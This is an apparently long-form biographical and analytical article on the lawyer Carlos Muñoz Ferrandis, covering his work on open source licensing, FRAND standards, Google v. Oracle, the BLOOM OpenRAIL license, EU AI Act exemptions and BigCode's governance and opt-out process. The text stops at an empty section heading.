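# Carlos Muñoz Ferrandis: a career in technology law, from open standards to AI licensing and compliance

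## Education and research on open source and technical standards

Carlos Muñoz Ferrandis is a lawyer who works on open source software, technical standards and the licensing and regulation of artificial intelligence. He is co-founder and chief operating officer of Alinia AI, which sells compliance controls for AI assistants. He did doctoral research at the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition in Munich and published on patents, copyright and open source between 2018 and 2022. He advised the OECD before becoming Tech and Regulatory Affairs Counsel at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to the AI, Data & Analytics Network's speaker page *Carlos Muñoz Ferrandis*. His article on OpenRAIL, a family of AI licenses with restrictions on use, is dated August 31, 2022 on his Hugging Face profile, *Carlos Muñoz Ferrandis*. Alinia AI announced its first funding in June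 2024 in *Alinia raises $2.4M in pre-seed funding to enable safe & controlled deployment*, and raised a second round in December 2025, according to Tech.eu's *Alinia AI*.

### Licenses, standards and patents

A license is legal permission to use, copy or change something protected by copyright or a patent, often on conditions. Copyright covers a program's code as written, while a patent covers an invention and can therefore apply to any program that works in the patented way, even one written independently. Most of the disputes Muñoz Ferrandis has written about arise from this difference.

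Open source software carries a license that lets anyone use, study, change and share it for any purpose. Permissive licenses, such as MIT and Apache 2.0, let users build closed commercial products on the software as long as they keep the copyright notice and, under Apache 2.0, mark the files they changed. Restrictive licenses, such as the GNU General Public License (GPL), require anyone who distributes a modified version to release it under the same license, a condition called copyleft.

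A technical standard is a specification that lets products from different makers work together, so that one company's phone can connect to another company's mast. Companies agree on standards in standards bodies such as ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute. Sometimes a member has patented the best technical solution. If the body adopts that solution, the patent becomes a standard-essential patent, meaning nobody can follow the standard without using it. The owner could then shut competitors out, so standards bodies ask members to promise licenses on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory (FRAND) terms. FRAND terms allow a royalty, but the two sides negotiate the amount.

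His later work involved model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who has them can run and modify the model. It is an open question how far copyright or patents protect them.

### Alicante and Munich

Muñoz Ferrandis's doctoral project, *The Rise of Open Source in Interoperability Standards*, examined new institutions that compete with the formal standards bodies by writing open source software for a standard. He asked how well the EU's legal framework for standardization could adapt to them, and which legal mechanisms might steer the change. His supervisors were Manuel Desantes Real and Aurelio López-Tarruella, who teaches private international law at the University of Alicante. Muñoz Ferrandis belonged to a research group on innovation policy and law at the same university.

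It is unclear whether or when he finished his doctorate. Alinia AI called him a "PhD graduate" of the Max Planck Institute in June 2024, and Tech.eu's *Alinia AI raises $2.4M for safe deployment of generative AI* (2024) repeated the phrase. The institute's page lists him as a doctoral student, without dates. A biography that PLI, a provider of training for lawyers, published during his time at Hugging Face mentions only "his PhD research", and the AI, Data & Analytics Network used similar wording for an event in December 2024. Doctorates at Max Planck institutes are awarded by universities, and none of these sources names a university that conferred his or gives a date of defense.

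By September 2018 Muñoz Ferrandis had an LL.M., a master's degree in law, but his published biographies do not name the institution where he took it or mention his first law degree. In *Carlos Muñoz Ferrandis*, his own profile for the technology conference series apidays, he mentioned experience in telecoms, the Internet of Things and fintech, and in legal strategy, regulatory policy and academia, but named no employer before Hugging Face.

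### Apache 2.0 at ETSI

*Integrating Open Source Into De Jure Standardization* (Muñoz Ferrandis and Tapia, 2018) examines a conflict at ETSI. Telecom companies wanted to move network functions from dedicated hardware to software. ETSI drafted the specification in its usual way, but in 2016 it also started an open source project, OSM, to write a reference implementation, which is working code that shows how to follow the standard. The results of testing that code would inform the next draft. ETSI chose the Apache 2.0 license for the project but kept its FRAND policy for patents.

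In a hypothetical case, a router maker wants to sell a product that follows a patented standard. It downloads reference code that several companies contributed under Apache 2.0. Company A wrote part of the code and owns an essential patent on the method that part implements. Company B owns another essential patent but contributed no code.

The copyright license lets the router maker copy, change and redistribute all of the code for free, and sell a closed product that contains it. This permission would be of little use alone, because running the code means using the patented methods, so Apache 2.0 adds a patent clause. Each contributor grants everyone who receives the code a perpetual, worldwide, royalty-free license to any of its patents that its contribution necessarily infringes, either alone or in combination with the project as it stood when the contribution was submitted. Company A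 therefore cannot charge the router maker for its patent. If the router maker sues anyone for patent infringement over the code, it loses the patent licenses it received under Apache 2.0, which lawyers call patent retaliation.

Company B has granted no license, so the router maker still needs one from B, which may ask for a FRAND royalty. If the router maker discards the project's code and writes its own software from the published standard, Apache 2.0 does not protect it against A either, because A's grant covers only the project's code.

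If A's FRAND rate were 50 cents a device and the router maker shipped ten million devices, A could seek $5 million under ETSI's policy. If A has contributed the code, it gets no royalties from anyone who uses it. The two promises do not strictly contradict each other in law, because FRAND also allows a price of zero. But a company that funds its research with royalties would lose income by contributing, so it has good reason to keep its engineers from working on the code.

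Muñoz Ferrandis and Tapia saw dangers for the router maker too. Reference code can infringe patents that are not essential to the standard, because a programmer chose one method over another. ETSI asks the owner of an essential patent for a FRAND promise and, failing that, looks for a different technology. The open source project had no such procedure. A patent owner who had contributed no code could refuse a license, favor large firms over small ones, or wait until the code was widely used and then sue for high royalties. They also expected companies to cite the free implementation when negotiating FRAND rates, even with patent owners who had stayed out of the project.

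They rejected a royalty-free rule for ETSI and proposed four alternatives. ETSI could use the BSD license with a notice that it covered only copyright, or it could leave the coding to the Linux Foundation, which hosts open source projects, and keep it separate from standard-setting. It could also copy the policy of the OpenAirInterface project, which licenses patents free of charge for study, testing and research and on FRAND terms for other uses. Or it could amend Apache 2.0 to keep the copyright license free but license essential patents on FRAND terms.

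The last two proposals would bring the code into the standards body, but it would no longer be open source as the paper defines the term, a problem the paper does not discuss. The paper adopts the criteria of the Open Source Initiative, the organization that approves open source licenses. Those criteria rule out limits on the field in which people use a program, and they require that the rights reach every recipient without a further license. OpenAirInterface's distinction between research and commercial use fails the first requirement. An amended Apache 2.0 that requires commercial users to negotiate over patents is hard to reconcile with the second.

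Claudia Tapia was Ericsson's director of patent policy and legal academic research, as the byline disclosed. Ericsson had money at stake. IAM's *Patricio Delgado*, a profile of an Ericsson vice president, mentions licensing programs and patent portfolios from 2G to 5G, and Ericsson's *Bernardo Matos* describes a director whose job is to represent the company in patent debates at bodies such as ETSI. To show that Apache 2.0 drove important companies away, the paper reported that Nokia, Huawei and Ericsson had decided not to join OSM, but it cited no statement of their reasons. Of the three, Ericsson employed Tapia and had an interest in changing the rules.

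The legal analysis is sound regardless of who paid for it, since the patent clause works as described. The forecast that most key contributors would leave under royalty-free rules is weaker. A year later, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre still described the effect of patent and copyright rules on the two sides' willingness to cooperate as "not yet fully understood" in *The relationship between open source software and standard setting* (2019).

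The opposing view is that standards should be royalty-free. The British government, for example, calls a software standard open only if the essential rights are royalty-free, on terms that suit both open source and proprietary products. The World Wide Web Consortium has long followed a royalty-free patent policy for web standards. An open source project often has no sales from which to pay a royalty, and it cannot collect even a modest fee per copy because anyone may pass the code on, leaving no way to count the copies. To supporters of this view, FRAND looks neutral only between companies that can afford to negotiate. Lasota, Häuer and colleagues (2025) still advocate this position, and opened *Sovereign and Sustainable Infrastructure Powered by Open Standards and Open-Source* by rebuking what they called the proprietary status quo.

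Muñoz Ferrandis and Tapia responded by pointing to the cost of research, citing a Boston Consulting Group estimate that 4G took 320 companies nine years and over a million hours of work. Without royalties, they argued, firms would invest in closed systems instead, and consumers would eventually be worse off. The web is a counterexample to this as a general claim, but the argument is more plausible for cellular radio, where research is expensive and some firms sell little besides the results.

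### Degrees of openness

Both camps describe their work as "open". In *Open standards and open source*, Zafrilla Díaz-Marta and Muñoz Ferrandis (2020) argued that a standard can be more or less open in each of three dimensions: innovation, standardization and the exploitation of intellectual property. Roughly, these concern how the technology is developed, how a group turns it into a standard, and on what terms the owners license their rights. So a standards body may let everyone into its meetings and still charge for its patents, and a company may give its code away but let no one else make decisions about it.

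Muñoz Ferrandis used the scheme in an undated talk, whose slides credit Vicente Zafrilla Díaz-Marta as his research partner. In *Hybridization of Open Standardization Models*, he rated formal telecom standards as open in innovation and standardization but "semi-open" in intellectual property, because of FRAND. He also rated standards that grow out of open source projects as "semi-open" in intellectual property. A supporter of royalty-free standards would object that FRAND licensors can demand payment, while open source licensors do not. The rating has some merit, because open source licenses also impose conditions, such as copyleft and patent retaliation. But the scale has too few steps to distinguish these conditions from royalties, which can exclude developers who cannot pay.

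The talk's main subject was hybrid standardization, in which a standards body starts to write software as well as specifications. EU competition law already covered the older model through Article 101 of the EU treaty, which forbids agreements that restrict competition, and Article 102, which forbids the abuse of a dominant position, for instance through essential patents. Muñoz Ferrandis asked what changes once the body also issues code. Factions inside it may deceive one another, and the reference implementation may by itself affect the market. The 2018 paper had described one way this could happen, in which customers take the body's code for the official version and rival versions become harder to sell. Such code also has benefits, which *Open Source Software reference implementations for standards* (Gamalielsson, Lundell and colleagues, 2024) lists as checking that a standard can work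 in practice, testing whether products work together, and sending corrections back to the drafters.

*Open Source, ICT Standards and Softwarisation* (Zafrilla Diaz-Marta and Muñoz Ferrandis, 2022), a 24-page working paper, takes up the same subject and examines effects both for and against competition. The slides end with questions, including whether standards need open source licenses written specifically for them.

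### Google v. Oracle

In April 2021 he turned from patents to copyright. Google had copied part of the Java programming interface, the names and commands programmers use to call ready-made functions, for its Android phones. On April 5 the US Supreme Court ruled 6-2 for Google. Tran and Kido (2021) summarized the ruling in *Google v. Oracle*, writing that the copying of about 11,500 lines was fair use, the American doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent.

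Muñoz Ferrandis dated his ten-page comment, *Google v Oracle* (2021), two days later. He approved of the outcome, because programs need shared interfaces to work together, but objected to how the judges reached it. In his view, they relied on fair use to achieve a balance that copyright law was failing to provide, which he called an "exceptional instrumentalization" of the doctrine.

*Interfaces and Interoperability After Google v. Oracle*, in the Texas Law Review, notes that the Court merely assumed, for the sake of argument, that copyright covered the interface. The article argues that several appeals courts had already denied protection to the parts of programs that make interoperability possible, and it advises future defendants to make this argument. If that is right, the Court did take a detour, as Muñoz Ferrandis thought. But his larger claim, that innovation had overwhelmed copyright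 law, would then go too far, because the law had an answer and the Court declined to rule on it.

### Open source as strategy in AI

His last publication as a doctoral researcher applied these questions to machine learning. In *Open sourcing AI*, Muñoz Ferrandis and Duque Lizarralde (2022) asked why companies with the largest AI patent portfolios also gave away so much AI software. Marta Duque Lizarralde, a doctoral candidate at the Technical University of Munich, contributed equally to the paper. Of the 60 open source AI projects they examined, single companies had released 42 and research centers only two.

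| License | Projects |
|---|---|
| Apache 2.0 | 42 |
| MIT | 8 |
| BSD, two versions | 6 |
| GPL family (restrictive) | 4 |

Permissive licenses thus covered 56 of the 60. The authors attributed this to business strategy. Other companies readily adopt permissively licensed code because they can build closed products on it, and they avoid the GPL partly because its terms are hard to interpret. Wide adoption can then make a tool the standard. Google gave away TensorFlow, a framework for building machine learning models, which created demand for its cloud computing.

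The 2018 paper described the Apache 2.0 patent clause as a threat to innovators, but this paper presents it as an attraction. Its clear terms reassure companies that worry about patents, and its retaliation rule discourages them from suing. The two papers are compatible because the clause affects companies differently depending on how they make money. A patent owner that lives on royalties loses them by contributing code, while Google loses little because it makes its money in a neighboring market. Muñoz Ferrandis and Duque Lizarralde warned smaller contributors that software free of charge still comes with conditions, and advised them to read the terms before joining.

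The evidence is limited to 60 projects, chosen partly for their sponsors and surrounding ecosystems, so the sample naturally contains many companies building ecosystems. The researchers inferred the companies' motives from the licenses and earlier literature, without asking the companies. A survey of 441 respondents for the European Commission, which they cite, also found that permissive licenses were the most common. This supports the licensing pattern but not the inferred motives. The field has since grown far beyond the sample. In *The Business of Open-Sourcing Artificial Intelligence*, Osborne (2025) counted more than a million open source AI repositories.

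The article's most lasting question is whether a trained model contains anything to license. An open source license grants conditional permission under copyright, so it depends on a copyright existing. Program code is normally copyrighted, but a trained model may not be, because a machine produced its numbers and the law protects only original human expression. Patents offer little more protection, since weights count as mathematics unless they form part of an invention with a specific technical use. Muñoz Ferrandis and Duque Lizarralde found companies releasing whole frameworks, including models, under one license, and noted that the license might only appear to cover parts in which nobody held any rights. They also left open whether copyleft on a model would extend to the weights that training produces.

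## Legal work in BigScience and the license for the BLOOM model

After studying licenses, Muñoz Ferrandis wrote one in BigScience, a research collaboration that Hugging Face coordinated from May 2021 to July 2022. *Stronger Together* (Pistilli, Jernite and colleagues, 2023), which he co-wrote, reports more than 1,000 volunteers. *BLOOM* (2022), the paper on the resulting model, counts hundreds of people who contributed directly to something the project released. The collaboration trained BLOOM, a multilingual language model with 176 billion parameters, on a French public supercomputer and published its weights. One reason for the project, according to *BigScience* (Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues, 2022), was that private companies were training most models of that size without outside scrutiny.

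The volunteers split into 30 working groups. One group, Ethical and Legal Scholarship, produced an ethical charter for the project and a license for the model. It also held a week-long event where 30 legal scholars studied the law that applied to such models in different countries.

Akiki and colleagues credit the license to the group, but other sources name individuals. The RAIL Initiative, which promotes "responsible AI licenses", said it had co-developed the text. When a general version came out in August 2022, the RAIL Initiative's *BigScience Open RAIL-M License* listed Muñoz Ferrandis and the AI researcher Danish Contractor as contacts and thanked Jenny Lee for her work on the license. *Social Context of LLMs* (Jernite, Talat and colleagues, 2022), which Muñoz Ferrandis and Contractor wrote with three others, explained the thinking behind the license. In October 2022, a panel moderator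 introduced Muñoz Ferrandis as "one of the drafters", according to the Open Source Initiative's transcript, *How can the society as a whole maintain control of AI systems?* He told the panel that a year earlier he had been doing his PhD when "suddenly I got into developing a license for a large language model". He was therefore one of several drafters, and he became the license's most visible advocate. It is unclear whether he also chaired the legal group.

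### From use restrictions to OpenRAIL

The idea of using licenses to restrict how AI is used predates Muñoz Ferrandis's involvement. The RAIL Initiative dates from 2019, and Contractor, McDuff and colleagues circulated a first version of the argument in *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2022) in 2020. Muñoz Ferrandis was not among the paper's eight authors. They observed that companies were publishing ethical guidelines nobody could enforce, while legislation lagged behind the technology. Developers who worried about misuse could hold a model back, as OpenAI did when it offered GPT-3 only through its own servers, or release it and hope nobody misused it. Licenses offered a third option, since owners of intellectual property routinely attach conditions to its use. A developer could even base the conditions on a model's known weaknesses. One sample clause, for a weather model trained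 on data from the northeastern United States, prohibited using it to forecast weather anywhere else.

BigScience first considered a non-commercial license. Jernite and colleagues wrote that the participants dropped the idea because they could not define commercial use, and because a use could be harmful whether or not anyone made money from it. They turned to use restrictions instead.

After BLOOM's release, many people asked whether they could redistribute the model. They could, but this was not clear from the label RAIL, which also fit the research-only licenses Meta had used for some of its models. The RAIL Initiative's *From RAIL to Open RAIL*, which Muñoz Ferrandis co-wrote, defined the terms. A license is a RAIL if it forbids certain uses and requires anyone who passes the material on to impose at least the same restrictions. It is an OpenRAIL if the licensor also charges nothing and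 lets recipients relicense the material, and anything they build from it, on any terms they like as long as they keep the use restrictions. A final letter shows what the restrictions cover, such as M for models in OpenRAIL-M.

| Type of release | Example | Who can get a copy | Commercial use | Use restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open source | BLOOM's code (Apache 2.0) | Anyone | Yes | None |
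| OpenRAIL | BLOOM's weights | Anyone | Yes | Yes, and recipients must pass them on |
| Research-only RAIL | Meta's OPT | Researchers | No | Yes |
| Closed | GPT-3 | Nobody outside the company | On the company's terms | On the company's terms |

### The text of the license

The BLOOM license, dated May 19 (BigScience, 2022), takes its copyright grant, patent grant and patent retaliation rule from Apache 2.0. Muñoz Ferrandis had analyzed the retaliation rule in his paper on ETSI.

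An attachment to the license lists 13 forbidden uses. Users may not break the law with the model, exploit minors, spread falsehoods in order to harm people, or expose personal information that could hurt someone. They may not publish machine-written text without labeling it, harass people or impersonate them. The list also forbids fully automated decisions that damage a person's legal rights, two kinds of discrimination, manipulation of vulnerable groups, medical advice, and uses in justice, law enforcement, immigration and asylum. According to Jernite and colleagues, the drafters based the list on the uses that BLOOM's model card (the document describing the model's purpose and limits) advised against, participants' opinions, scientific evidence and the draft EU AI Act.

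Anyone who distributes the model must include the restrictions as an enforceable term in the contract with the next user, provide a copy of the license and mark changed files. Offering the model over the internet counts as distribution. The same duties apply to derivatives, including a new model trained on BLOOM's output to behave like BLOOM. This resembles copyleft, but OpenRAIL does not require distributors to pass on the freedom to share. A company may therefore sell a closed version of BLOOM as long as its customers accept the 13 restrictions.

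BigScience claims no rights in the model's output, but users are accountable for that output, and the restrictions on using the model also apply to it.

The BLOOM license is weakest on what happens after a breach. Unlike the sample license by Contractor and colleagues, it has no clause letting the licensor terminate the agreement and demand every copy back. It reserves a right to restrict misuse "remotely or otherwise", but BigScience has no practical way to disable weights that users have already downloaded. The same paragraph of the license requires users to make reasonable efforts to run the latest version. Some users feared this would force them onto worse versions, and a later variant of the license dropped the requirement.

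The general license, which BigScience (2022) dated August 18, made the BLOOM license's text usable for any model, including image generators. The RAIL Initiative described the two licenses as almost the same. One small change allowed impersonation with the person's consent. Stable Diffusion, an image generator released that month, used its own adaptation. According to the RAIL Initiative's *FAQ*, that version deleted clause (e), on labeling machine-made content, and clause (g), on impersonation. These were the restrictions most relevant to deepfakes, which (g) mentioned by name.

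### A fraud detector under the license

Suppose a small software firm adapts BLOOM to read insurance claims and predict which customers will commit fraud. It may download the weights, train them further on old claims and charge for the result without paying or asking permission. If BLOOM were licensed under Apache 2.0, the firm would have few other obligations.

Under the BLOOM license, the outcome depends on who buys the tool. If the police buy it, the last restriction applies directly, because it covers law enforcement and gives predicting that someone will commit fraud as an example. The restriction applies less clearly to an insurer. It mentions fraud only as an example of uses in justice, law enforcement, immigration and asylum, and an insurer handling its own claims is arguably doing none of these. But if the software rejects claims by itself, it probably breaches the ban on fully automated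 decisions. Adding a human reviewer would solve that problem, but another clause forbids any use that has the effect of harming people based on their behavior or their "known or predicted" personal characteristics. A fraud score that costs an honest customer a payout fits that description quite well.

If the firm goes ahead, its contract with the insurer must contain all 13 restrictions. The insurer may not forward the scores to prosecutors, because the restrictions cover output too.

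The firm could also ask for an exemption, but if it had a product to ship, it would have good reason to pick another model. The RAIL Initiative advised people with a harmless but forbidden use to contact the licensor, who might authorize it. But BLOOM's license defines the licensor as "the participants of BigScience", a group of more than 1,000 volunteers whose project ended in July 2022. The RAIL Initiative names two of its working groups as governing the license.

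### His reasons and the objections

Muñoz Ferrandis started from the premise that a model is harder to predict than ordinary software. He told the Open Source Initiative's panel that someone who releases a model cannot know how people will use it. He therefore considered open source licenses unsuitable, because they are not allowed to restrict any uses. In a column, *Responsible AI Licenses* (Muñoz Ferrandis, 2023), he asked whether developers really wanted to tell the world "Do whatever you want with it, I don´t care?", and admitted that this was something of a caricature.

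Muñoz Ferrandis acknowledged that such a license is not open source, telling Analytics India Magazine in 2022 that the definition of open source leaves no room for restrictions based on ethics. The RAIL Initiative makes the same point in its FAQ. He was more candid here than he and Tapia had been about their own proposals in their 2018 paper. He and the initiative still called OpenRAIL "open", since anyone may use, change and sell the licensed material outside the forbidden areas. ScanCode LicenseDB, a public catalog of licenses, lists the BigScience license as "Proprietary Free".

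Stefano Maffulli, then head of the Open Source Initiative, pressed Muñoz Ferrandis on whether the definition was right. Maffulli said the founders of free software knew that their programs could end up in weapons, but rejected restrictions because these would slow the field down for little benefit. He asked whether AI researchers had considered that they might be slowing their own science. Muñoz Ferrandis replied with a point about incentives under the coming EU law and did not address the question. Use restrictions do have at least one drawback. Contractor and colleagues acknowledged that nobody may add them to code under version 3 of the GPL, so that code cannot be freely combined with material that carries them.

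His second premise was that the restrictions follow from what a particular model can and cannot do. *Responsible AI licenses* (Muñoz Ferrandis), an article for the OECD, ties them to the licensor's concerns about the technology's capabilities and limitations. The BLOOM restrictions only partly fit this premise, since a ban on medical advice reflects a model's unreliability but a ban on harassment would make sense for any tool.

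Critics also found the clauses vague or too broad. *Community feedback on the BLOOM Responsible AI License*, a thread that the user yjernite opened on Hugging Face, contains a complaint from a researcher who hides messages in ordinary-looking text, a technique that could help people evade censorship. Clause (e) forbids generating text "without expressly and intelligibly disclaiming that the text is machine generated". Such a label would defeat the purpose of hiding the message, so the clause threatened his whole field. A BigScience representative thanked him and promised to discuss it with the others. The complaint is strong because the clause is clear and still catches a use that its drafters would probably have welcomed. The August license had already narrowed the wording a little, and arguably restricts only text that someone then places in some context, so laboratory experiments might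 be safe, but actual use against a censor would still be restricted.

The drafters generally answered that the license was flexible, since users could ask for permission and later licensors could write better lists. This approach defeats much of the purpose of an open license. Kit Walsh of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told the panel that a license is valuable because users know for certain what they may do without being sued. Users who must first ask the licensor don't have that certainty.

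Muñoz Ferrandis cared more about a third premise, that licenses spread norms. In his column he called licenses "value carriers". He argued that developers choose the GPL or MIT for the message it sends, and that if restrictions pass from license to license for long enough, people will come to respect them as custom. Kat Walsh, general counsel of Creative Commons, had once believed something similar but no longer did. She said on the panel that many people who think about a community's norms have never read its licenses, and that her organization keeps its advice on good behavior separate from its legal terms. Muñoz Ferrandis answered that developers use licenses as social institutions and do not care whether copyright backs them.

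Whether a license rests on copyright or contract matters to courts, even if it may not matter to developers. Months earlier, Muñoz Ferrandis and Duque Lizarralde had asked whether model weights contain anything that copyright protects. If they do not, a licensor has to rely on contract law, which is less useful against someone who never agreed to the license. Pistilli and colleagues noted that most licenses can be enforced only with a valid copyright claim, and that countries treat even ordinary open source licenses differently. German courts and a US appeals court have treated a breach of such a license as copyright infringement. In France, the owner must choose between suing for infringement and suing for breach of contract.

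### Who enforces the restrictions

The hardest objection to these licenses is that nobody enforces them. *Open RAIL M Unclear* (2023) describes a case in which BigScience releases a model, another company improves it, and someone uses the improved version to harass a person online. It is unclear whether the victim could sue, or whether BigScience could sue the harasser, with whom it has no contract, or the company in the middle for failing to act.

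Muñoz Ferrandis answered part of this in a column published four months later. He wrote that everyone who redistributes the model becomes a licensor and may enforce the restrictions, which he called decentralized control, but that "enforcement is not a duty". On that view, the company in the middle may sue the harasser or do nothing. He did not say whether the victim has any claim, and the license does not mention one.

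His co-drafter Contractor had taken a stricter line, writing with colleagues that licenses "are only useful if they are enforced" and that unenforced ones could become a new form of ethics washing, in which companies display principles they do not follow. They suggested that volunteers publish lists of violations and that lawyers take cases for free. The RAIL Initiative's FAQ recommends a friendly message first, then a complaint to the platform that hosts the offending model, and a lawsuit only as an exception. A complaint to the platform is the most practical of these, but it works only if the model is in public view, so it would not stop the firm with the fraud detector, which would run it on a private server.

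Muñoz Ferrandis told the panel that the restrictions might dissuade some users and prevent "some very minimal percentage of misuses". Luis Villa, a lawyer who has helped draft several open source licenses, pointed out that those users would be large organizations, whose legal departments read licenses, because individual bad actors ignore them. This suggests that the clauses on policing and automated decisions, whose likely violators are governments and companies, are more effective deterrents than the clauses on harassment and impersonation.

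### Adoption

The licenses still spread quickly. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (McDuff, Korjakow et al., 2024), which Muñoz Ferrandis wrote with 11 co-authors, examined the 174,163 model repositories on Hugging Face that listed a license in January 2024.

| Date | Repositories under RAIL licenses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | 209 | 1% |
| January 2023 | 4,035 | 10% |
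| January 2024 | 41,700 | 24% |

Only Apache 2.0, with 38%, had a larger share. RAIL licenses ranked fourth by downloads, behind Apache, MIT and Creative Commons, so some of the most popular models used other licenses.

The count probably overstates how many developers deliberately chose these licenses. Text-to-image models were the most common type under them, which McDuff and colleagues attributed to Stable Diffusion. Anyone who publishes a modified Stable Diffusion has to keep its restrictions, so thousands of repositories may have them because of one decision by Stable Diffusion's makers.

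The researchers also compared 77 clauses from seven licenses and reduced them to 22 distinct restrictions. Almost all the licenses addressed discrimination, disinformation and lawbreaking, but they differed on medicine and the military. Interviews with four developers who had chosen such licenses showed why the texts varied. Existing licenses did not fit their projects, and they lacked the legal skill to adapt one. One said that licensing was "not our expertise". The researchers concluded that the licenses needed standard clauses from which developers could choose. The RAIL Initiative later launched a tool for this, as VentureBeat's *New open license generator helps ensure responsible AI use* reported. Several of the researchers had written the licenses they were studying, and they interviewed nobody who had to comply with one. The study therefore measures how often developers attached the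 restrictions, but provides no evidence that the restrictions changed anyone's behavior.

The 24% figure is almost three years old and may no longer hold, given how much the field has grown. The license's place in the field's history is more certain. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025), a study of 14 language model projects, credits BigScience with pioneering norms for governing and licensing open models, and names the RAIL license as an example.

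### Status under the EU AI Act

One argument for OpenRAIL was that it could fill a gap until legislation arrived. In October 2022, Muñoz Ferrandis expected legislation to take three years. He was nearly right, as the EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025.

He also expected the law to encourage licenses like his. A Czech draft of July 2022 would have exempted general-purpose systems from the heavy duties for high-risk AI if their developers explicitly ruled out high-risk uses. He told the panel that a developer could do this with use restrictions and save tens or hundreds of thousands in compliance costs, but that an open source license would not help.

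The final Act sets a different condition for exempting open models. inno3's *Open Source and AI*, an analysis of the law, explains that Article 53(2) exempts providers of general-purpose models from writing technical documentation and informing the companies that build on their models. To qualify, a provider must release the model under a "free and open source" license that permits access, use, modification and distribution, and must publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use. The provider still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. Models powerful enough to pose a systemic risk get no exemption.

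Whether an OpenRAIL model qualifies for the exemption depends on how strictly one reads "use". The license permits any use outside its list of 13 prohibitions, but a recital of the Act describes free and open source licenses as letting people "freely" use and modify the material, which is hard to reconcile with such a list. inno3 considers the Act's definition loose enough to let companies pass off models with restrictive clauses as open, and regards such clauses as contrary to open source. According to inno3, the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 clarify that putting a model on Hugging Face does not count as monetizing it, but that selling services around it may forfeit the exemption. inno3 reports no ruling on use restrictions. Apache 2.0 is safer for a developer who wants the exemption without a dispute, so the incentive is the opposite of the one Muñoz Ferrandis had predicted.

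## Counsel at Hugging Face: BigCode and AI regulation

Muñoz Ferrandis joined Hugging Face in 2022, probably by August 31, the date of his OpenRAIL article on the company's site. By October, when the Open Source Initiative held its panel, he was Tech and Regulatory Affairs Counsel. In an undated interview, *AI and Open Innovation*, Zeta Alpha introduced him as a PhD researcher and co-lead of BigScience's legal and ethical working group, without mentioning Hugging Face.

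His departure is harder to date. The byline of an August 2, 2023 column lists him at Hugging Face. A December 2023 BigCode paper does too, but papers often give the affiliation an author had while doing the work. By June 2024 he was at Alinia AI, so he held the Hugging Face post for roughly one to two years.

According to PLI, he led the company's work on responsible AI licensing and on regulatory experimentation, or trying out rules on a small scale. Hugging Face has no separate public policy department, so researchers, engineers and the legal team share the work.

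Some of the job was routine. From his Hugging Face account, he took part in threads where users asked whether they could use BLOOM commercially or generate sample disinformation for research. He also opened a thread on a model called Beatles_Poetry to point out that its license left out the BLOOM restrictions. The RAIL Initiative recommends this kind of friendly message as a first step against violations. He used the same account to publish his own license, the AI ORUS License, with an FAQ.

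### Open governance in BigCode

Most of the work he published in this job came out of BigCode, a research collaboration that Hugging Face organized with ServiceNow, a business software company. BigCode built language models that write program code. The main one, StarCoder, was released in May 2023 and has 15.5 billion parameters.

Publishing a model's weights lets outsiders use the model but gives them no say in how the developers made it. Open governance lets outsiders take part in decisions during development, such as which data to use and on what terms to release the model. *StarCoder* (Li, Ben Allal and colleagues, 2023) observes that outsiders rarely get that chance, even when a company publishes both the model and its training data.

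BigCode had 675 participants from 62 countries. Working groups and task forces made the technical decisions, and Muñoz Ferrandis was on the core team that supported the project's leaders, Harm de Vries of ServiceNow and Leandro von Werra of Hugging Face. The two companies also supplied the computers, including the Hugging Face cluster of 512 graphics processors used to train StarCoder. In the scheme Muñoz Ferrandis had developed with Zafrilla Díaz-Marta, a project can be open in one dimension and less so in another. BigCode fits this description because hundreds of people could contribute and object, but the two companies controlled the resources the project depended on.

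Muñoz Ferrandis was a corresponding author of the project's Governance Card, which records these arrangements. The card is based on the model card but describes the project instead of the model, including who makes decisions, who funds the work, and how the project handles consent, privacy and release. In *BigCode*, Muñoz Ferrandis and Hughes (2023) hoped that policymakers and later projects would use it. Outsiders can use the card to hold the project to what it says about itself, although members of the project wrote it.

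His work on StarCoder was legal and organizational. He is one of the StarCoder paper's 67 authors, most of whom built the model, cleaned the data or tested the results. One engineering task was to remove passwords and personal details from the training code. The project paid 1,399 crowd workers in 35 countries to label examples, and engineers trained a detection model on the 22,950 items the workers had marked.

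### Consent and the opt-out

BigCode built The Stack, a 6.4-terabyte dataset of training code, from public repositories on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share their work. It accepted only code under 193 types of permissive license. Leaving out copyleft code avoided a dispute over whether a model trained on such code must carry the same license.

Someone who chose the MIT license in 2012 was probably not thinking about language models, so BigCode let developers opt out. They could enter their GitHub username into a tool called "Am I in The Stack", see which of their repositories were in the dataset, and ask for them to be removed. By the time the engineers prepared StarCoder's training data, 44 people had opted out.

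The project could have asked for permission first. Li and colleagues wrote that explicit consent to use personal data is difficult to obtain at this scale. The same holds for code, since many repositories are abandoned and others have dozens of contributors. An opt-in dataset would have been far smaller, and probably too small to train a competitive model. This is a good practical reason for not asking first, but developers who said nothing had still not agreed to the use of their code.

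The Governance Card summarizes the reasons given by some of those who left. They thought the project should have asked permission, or that it was unfair to use their code without paying. Some feared that the model's output might be traced back to them and make them legally liable. The first objection is the hardest to answer, because an opt-out helps only people who have heard of it. The figure of 44 mostly measures how many developers knew about the tool and cared enough to use it.

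Timing was another weakness. Muñoz Ferrandis and Hughes admitted that some developers who wanted to opt out could not do so while models were in training. The project planned to update the dataset regularly and required downloaders to switch to the latest version, but nobody knows how to reliably remove particular code from a trained model.

Copied repositories are a more basic problem. Suppose a programmer publishes a small library under the MIT license and 50 others copy it into their own projects, as the license allows. If she opts out, the project removes her repository from The Stack, but the 50 copies stay under other people's names. Removing duplicates before training does not help her, because one of those copies would still be kept. To honor her wish, the project would have to search every repository for her code by content instead of by owner.

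BigCode did build a content search for another purpose. A model that reproduces a passage of code leaves out the author's notice, which permissive licenses usually require. StarCoder: Dataset Search checks whether generated code matches the training data and, if so, shows where it came from so that the user can look up the license. The user still has to do that work, but the tool addresses the notice requirement, the one condition that nearly all of the 193 licenses share.

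### A license for company lawyers

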